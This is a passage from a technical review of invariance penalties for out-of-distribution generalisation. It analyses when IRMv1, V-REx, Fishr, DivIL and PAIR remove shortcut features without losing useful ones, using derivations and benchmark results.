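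The median has another weakness. The paper proves that its sample estimate is accurate when, among other conditions, at least half of the spurious features vary noticeably. But if only ten of 100 features are spurious, the median can be near zero even when all ten vary widely, so the individual ranges are worth checking too.

The median can also be positive without useful variation. On Colored MNIST it was 0.12 when the two environments had the same colour error rate, compared with 0.45 in the diverse setting. Repeating the calculation with shuffled environment labels would show how large a value chance alone produces. The measure also depends on when it is calculated. It fell from 0.040 to 0.011 during IRM training, presumably as the network suppressed colour, so a low value on IRM's own features can be a sign that the method is working.

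### Adding variation by augmentation or collection

Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples, can create variation that the original data lack. In the two-bit model with a colour error rate of 0.15 everywhere, copying the training set and colouring each copied example at random creates an environment where colour is wrong half the time. Across the two sets combined, colour is wrong 32.5% of the time, more often than the digit, so even ERM would predict according to the digit, although colour would still affect its confidence.

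This works only if the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. In Lin and colleagues' second process, colour is the invariant feature, so recolouring would destroy the feature the model needs. The pooled data cannot reveal this mistake, so deciding whether to recolour requires knowledge of the task. Rewriting the reasoning problems described earlier requires a similar judgement that changing the subject area does not change the logic. Some shortcuts are also hard to alter cleanly. Replacing the grass behind a cow may leave visible edges, which could become a new shortcut if they appear more often with one label.

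Deliberately collecting more varied data avoids artificial edits but requires similar knowledge, because someone has to guess which conditions would weaken the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues could choose how strong the shortcut was in each environment because they had inserted it themselves. With natural data, researchers might photograph cows on beaches and in barns, or collect X-rays taken before treatment.

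Adding even a moderately different environment can provide a lot more evidence. With colour error rates of 0.14 and 0.16, the ERM predictor's IRMv1 penalty is 0.00014. Adding an environment with a rate of 0.30 would raise it to 0.016, more than a hundredfold, without magnifying sampling error as extrapolation does. However, the new environment should not change how reliably the digit predicts the label, because Choe and colleagues found that IRMv1 fails when the label noise varies as much as the colour error rate.

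## Can a penalty remove shortcuts and keep useful features?

Varied environments help only if some penalty weight λ removes the shortcut without damaging the invariant features. IRM is designed to discard features that vary between environments, even useful ones. Sampling noise can also make a very large λ remove everything. In the two-bit model, the lower limit on λ rose steeply as the environments became more alike. λ also has an upper limit, and in some problems it is below the lower limit, so no λ works.

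### Measuring over-invariance

*DivIL* (Wang and colleagues) says over-invariance occurs when some of the invariant features predict the label as well as all of them do in training, but not at test. Horns might do this if all the cattle in the training set have them. Dropping the other features then doesn't increase the training loss, so even slight pressure towards fewer features can determine whether the network drops them. However, the definition doesn't mention a penalty, and an ERM network that used only horns would have the same fault, so blaming the penalty requires evidence that it makes the fault more common.

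Their synthetic test has eight invariant and eight spurious inputs. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1, every invariant input has mean 10$y$, with a standard deviation of 5, 3, 1 or 0.1 (two inputs for each value). The spurious inputs follow a copy of the label that is right 70% of the time in training and 30% at test. The researchers trained small networks with IRMv1 and V-REx, then measured the *strength* of each group of inputs by setting all the other inputs to zero and taking the length of the vector that the network's feature layers produced. The invariant inputs had unequal strengths, which the researchers interpret as over-invariance.

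Strength does not measure predictive information. Doubling the features and halving the classifier's weights doubles every strength but changes no prediction. A good predictor should also weight these inputs unequally. The best linear rule for independent Gaussian inputs weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, so an input with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 2,500 times the weight of one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5. Over-invariance as defined cannot occur in these data, because the invariant inputs have the same joint distribution with the label in training and test. Any subset that matches the full set in training therefore also matches it at test.

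The spurious relation does not vary across the training data. The copied label is right 70% of the time in every environment, and only the noise added to it changes. Even at the highest noise level, the sign of a spurious input reveals the copied label 99.9% of the time. The experiment therefore can't show whether a penalty removes a shortcut and keeps useful features when the environments are informative.

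The paper's pictures of graphs are closer to the definition. In several examples, an invariant-learning method highlighted only part of the structure that determines the label, and when a graph contained several such structures, the method usually highlighted only one. But the method was neither IRMv1 nor V-REx, and there was no ERM model for comparison.

### What the remedy recovers

DivIL adds a *contrastive loss* to the training loss and the invariance penalty. This loss is lower when two altered copies of one example have similar features and different examples have different features, so the network has to retain more detail. The method also sets a fixed share of the features in this loss to zero, which is meant to reduce overfitting to shortcuts. The contrastive loss does not separate invariant details from other details. Colour also distinguishes images, so the penalty is still needed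 to remove it.

The table gives the paper's results on Colored MNIST, averaged over five runs. Fishr is a related method that penalises differences in gradient variance between environments. The last two columns use greyscale test images to measure how well a network trained on coloured images recognises digits.

| Method | Reversed colours | With DivIL | Greyscale images | With DivIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
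| ERM | 14.2% | – | 70.7% | – |
| IRMv1 | 65.3% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| V-REx | 67.1% | 67.5% | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| Fishr | 69.2% | 69.3% | 70.4% | 70.4% |

The gains are smaller than the variation between runs, and DivIL was tuned over 12 combinations of its own settings. It did better on language inference, scoring 59.2% on the most unfamiliar test set against 54.7% for ERM and 55.5% for IRM. However, it was combined with a different invariance loss there.

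The greyscale columns are more informative than the gains. On greyscale images, IRMv1's network was 4 points less accurate than ERM's, which is better evidence of a lost useful feature than the strength measurements are. DivIL recovered only 0.3 points of that loss. Fishr's network nearly matched ERM's on greyscale images and was 55 points more accurate when the colours were reversed. So a penalty can remove most of the reliance on colour with little loss in digit recognition, at least with settings from the 2019 search, which had access to test data.

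### A threshold for each feature

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) uses the mathematics of Landau's theory of phase transitions to calculate how a feature's weight changes as λ grows. Landau's theory describes how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. Here λ corresponds to the temperature and the feature's weight to the magnetisation.

Their simplest model has one feature, whose weight in the prediction is the product $w\theta$ of two trainable numbers, as in a network with two layers. Three quantities matter:

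- The signal $a$ is the average of the feature times the label.
- The environmental sensitivity γ measures how much the feature varies between environments. (It is not the separation γ used earlier.)
- The weight decay μ is the strength of an ordinary penalty on large weights.

With a *quadratic* invariance penalty, the objective near zero weight is

$$\text{constant} - a\,w\theta + \tfrac12(\mu + \lambda\gamma)\,w^2 + \tfrac12\mu\,\theta^2.$$

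The term with $a$ rewards the network for using the feature, and the last two terms are the cost. If $\mu(\mu + \lambda\gamma)$ is at least $a^2$, the cost is at least as large as the reward for every $w$ and θ, and the feature gets no weight. It therefore vanishes at

$$\lambda = \frac{a^2/\mu - \mu}{\gamma}.$$

A *quartic* penalty is proportional to $(w\theta)^2$. Close to zero this is much smaller than the reward, so the penalty can shrink the feature but never eliminate it. With weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ on the two penalties, the feature's final weight is

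$$|w\theta| = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma},$$

where $m$ is the curvature of the training loss.

### When the useful feature disappears first

With μ = 0.1, $m$ = 1 and a quadratic penalty, a stable feature with $a$ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 is removed at λ = 24. A shortcut with a stronger signal, $a$ = 0.7, is removed at λ = 4.8 if it varies a lot across environments (γ = 1), but only at λ = 48 if it barely varies (γ = 0.1). The table gives the weights at several values of λ, treating each feature separately.

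| λ | Stable feature | Shortcut, γ = 1 | Shortcut, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 4.8 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the informative environments, any λ between 4.8 and 24 removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature. Lower values in this range are better because the stable feature's weight shrinks as λ increases. In the uninformative environments, no λ works. At λ = 24 the model has lost the stable feature while the shortcut still has a third of its original weight, so the two failures of IRM occur together and have the same cause. A usable range exists only if the shortcut's sensitivity is more than twice the stable feature's, since $a^2/\mu - \mu$ is 4.8 for the shortcut and 2.4 for the stable feature.

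A perfectly invariant feature would have a sensitivity of γ = 0 and no threshold. In practice, its measured sensitivity is positive because finite samples differ. Wang, He and Cui measured this sensitivity in one experiment, using a penalty that matches each feature's average across environments. It was 0.029 with 256 examples per environment and 0.0005 with 8,192, while the shortcut's was above 5 at both sample sizes. With the experiment's signal of 0.6 and weight decay of 0.2, the formula puts the stable feature's threshold near 56 for the small sample and 3,000 for the large one, and the shortcut's at about 0.6 for both. As the formula predicts, the stable feature was damaged earlier with the small sample.

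With a quartic penalty, the result depends on the ratio of the shortcut weight to the stable weight. In the informative environments, this ratio falls from 1.5 towards a limit of 0.15 as λ grows. At λ = 100, the weight is 0.036 on the stable feature and 0.006 on the shortcut. In the uninformative environments, the ratio stays at 1.5 for every λ, so the penalty reduces the model's confidence but not its relative dependence on the shortcut.

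These thresholds are exact only for the simplified model, and real features can interact. In another experiment, one feature contained the signal plus a background that changed between environments, and a second contained the same background with the opposite sign. Each feature was unstable, but their sum was stable because the backgrounds cancelled. Penalising each feature separately destroyed the useful sum, while a penalty that accounted for the cancellation kept it and removed the shortcut. However, the researchers used the true sensitivities in that penalty, which a finite number of environments cannot determine without further assumptions.

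### Where IRMv1 and V-REx fit

Both methods behave mainly like quartic penalties. Write β for a feature's weight $w\theta$, $c_e$ for the average of the feature times the label in environment $e$, and $q_e$ for the average of the feature squared. For small β,

$$\text{IRMv1: } \operatorname{mean}_e\big[(q_e\beta^2 - c_e\beta)^2\big] \approx \operatorname{mean}_e(c_e^2)\,\beta^2, \qquad \text{V-REx: } \approx \operatorname{Var}_e(c_e)\,\beta^2.$$

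This agrees with the earlier result that IRMv1 leaves a weight of about 105/λ on colour, which is never exactly zero. The V-REx formula assumes that a predictor that always outputs 0 has the same loss in every environment. If the losses differ, V-REx gains a quadratic term that can suppress or encourage a feature, depending on the data.

The leading term of V-REx's penalty measures how much a feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, so it is zero for an invariant feature. IRMv1's leading term depends instead on the size of the correlation, so it penalises a small weight on any predictive feature, including the digit. In the two-bit model with a digit error rate of 25%, a predictor βX₁ has an IRMv1 penalty of $(\beta^2 - 0.5\beta)^2$ in each environment. This penalty is zero at β = 0 and at the correct weight of 0.5, and rises to a peak between them. Wang, He and Cui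 predict that IRMv1 can respond irregularly as λ grows and drop features abruptly at large λ.

The experiments mostly support this classification. For the penalties with a quadratic term, the measured thresholds were close to the formula's, although 24 of the 52 settings had too few usable points for an estimate. With one stable feature, one shortcut and four noise features, V-REx reduced the shortcut gradually and IRMv1 behaved irregularly. The same broad patterns appeared in small neural networks, at different values of λ.

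The test most relevant to photographs used handwritten digits. The label depended on the digit, but a quarter of the labels were flipped. A bright patch in the corner served as the shortcut. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The patch alone had an average AUC of 0.85 in training and 0.15 at test, and a model that read the digits perfectly would score 0.75 on the noisy labels. In one version of the test, all four environments contained the same digit images, while in the other, each had different images, matched as closely as possible.

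| Digits in the environments | Method and λ | Response to the patch (ERM = 1) | AUC for the digit, clean labels | AUC with the patch reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | V-REx, 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx, 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr, 1,000,000 | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
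| Different | Fishr, 10,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When the digits were identical across environments, V-REx almost eliminated the response to the patch and kept the digit. IRMv1 damaged digit recognition earlier. When the digits differed, a tenfold increase in Fishr's λ removed most of the remaining response but also reduced the AUC for the digit from 0.967 to 0.914, and did not improve the overall test result. Real environments resemble this second version because they contain different images. However, the second version also had only a quarter as many images per environment, so the experiment does not separate the effect of different images from that of a smaller sample. All the points in the table were selected, and a user without test data might not find them.

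### Raising the penalty late in training

The hump in IRMv1's penalty is a reason to start training with a small λ. In the two-bit model with the original error rates and λ = 1,000, gradient descent from zero weights stops at about $0.001X_1$, which is almost the same as always predicting 0. Starting from the ERM predictor, it reaches about $0.54X_1 + 0.10X_2$. The objective is the same in both cases, but only the ERM predictor starts with enough weight on the digit to be past the hump.

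Researchers have raised the penalty weight λ late in training since the first experiments with IRM. Wang and colleagues kept the 2019 settings in their Colored MNIST tests, where λ is low until epoch 190 of 501 and then jumps to about 91,000. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) also imposed a large penalty after step 190 of 1,000, with weights from 10,000 to 100,000. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) started a related penalty at epoch 500 of 1,000 or 1,500, with weights from 100 to 100,000. Delaying the penalty does not protect features whose effects vary between environments. When Choraria and colleagues phased it in over 4,000 epochs, IRM still suppressed one such feature, even though it was a cause of the label.

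These papers adopted a schedule without comparing alternatives, but Krueger and colleagues compared some in an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*. They found the timing critical for both IRM and V-REx on Colored MNIST and got the best results by raising λ after about 100 epochs. An exponential schedule did significantly worse, though still better than chance. They hypothesise that a network should first learn the predictive features and then use the penalty to select among them. They suggest raising λ when the model begins to overfit the training environments, which a user can detect without test data.

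That rule determines when to raise λ but not by how much. Raising λ too late can also fail, because a network that has memorised its training labels can have a penalty close to zero whatever features it uses. Wang, He and Cui kept λ constant in their digit experiments, so their results may understate how well IRMv1 can do with a better schedule.

### Conflict between the loss and the penalty

In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen and colleagues treat training as a problem with several objectives instead of one weighted sum. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other model is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The paper repairs IRMv1 by adding the V-REx penalty, which makes the invariant predictor Pareto optimal in the two-bit case where IRMv1 fails. But training with a fixed λ may still not find that predictor.

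Suppose model A has a loss of 0.2 and a penalty of 1, model B has 0.7 and 0.4, and model C has 1 and 0. All three are Pareto optimal. If we choose the model with the lowest sum of the loss and λ times the penalty, A beats B when λ is below 0.83, and C beats B when λ is above 0.75. These ranges cover every λ, so we never choose B, even if it is the model that drops the shortcut and keeps most of the useful features.

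The PAIR method first trains with ERM alone, then continues training while adjusting the weights on the loss and two penalties, IRMv1 and V-REx, to reach a preset balance. In most experiments this balance strongly favoured the penalties, with preferences of 1 for the loss, 10¹⁰ for IRMv1 and 10¹² for V-REx. On the original Colored MNIST, PAIR reached 68.6% to 69.2%, depending on which gradients it used, compared with 65.8% for the same penalties at fixed weights and 68.6% for V-REx alone. On a variant of the dataset, PAIR also did better than a search over fixed penalty weights and lengths of ERM pretraining. Adaptive weights therefore seem to help, but PAIR beat V-REx alone by at most 0.6 percentage points on the original Colored MNIST.

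The results on six datasets from WILDS are harder to interpret. PAIR beat ERM on four of them, whereas IRMv1 beat it on one.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | IRMv1 | Both penalties, fixed weights | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 70.3% | 64.2% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 66.3% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Satellite images, worst-region accuracy | 32.3% | 30.0% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
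| Camera traps, macro F1 | 30.8 | 15.1 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Poverty maps, worst-case correlation | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cell images, average accuracy | 29.9% | 8.2% | 28.7% | 28.8% |

On the cell images, accuracy rose from 8.2% with IRMv1 to 28.7% with both penalties. The extra penalty is unlikely to have produced this 20-point gain by itself. The gain more plausibly comes from differences in the penalty weights or in the amount of initial ERM training. If so, the IRMv1 baseline had discarded useful features unnecessarily.

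PAIR also includes a rule for choosing among trained models that considers the penalties as well as validation accuracy. The rule raised IRMv1's accuracy in DomainBed's reversed Colored MNIST environment from 9.9% to 24.2% without using test data. That is still much worse than guessing, and accuracy in the two other environments fell by 5 and 8 points.

### Forbidding any loss of training accuracy

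Sener and Koltun minimise the penalty only among models that already minimise the training loss, which protects useful features more directly. Their algorithm lets each update differ from the gradient of the training loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps. In practice, it chooses whether to keep or reverse the sign of the gradient for each parameter. Because the allowed difference shrinks, the penalty has the most influence early in training and the least at the end, the opposite of the usual schedule for IRM.

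The constraint helped on natural data. It improved CORAL, the feature-matching method, on all seven WILDS datasets tested, and the constrained version beat ERM on five. On DomainBed it raised V-REx's average accuracy from 65.6% to 67.7%, compared with 66.6% for ERM. More than half of that gain came from DomainNet, where V-REx went from 7 points behind ERM to slightly ahead. These results support the view that penalties often do harm by removing features that the training loss would have kept. The constraint slows training because the algorithm computes a separate gradient for each environment in a batch.

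The constraint also preserves any shortcut that lowers the training loss. On Colored MNIST, the constraint raised V-REx's average accuracy over the three environments only from 51.8% to 52.7%. ERM averaged 51.5%.
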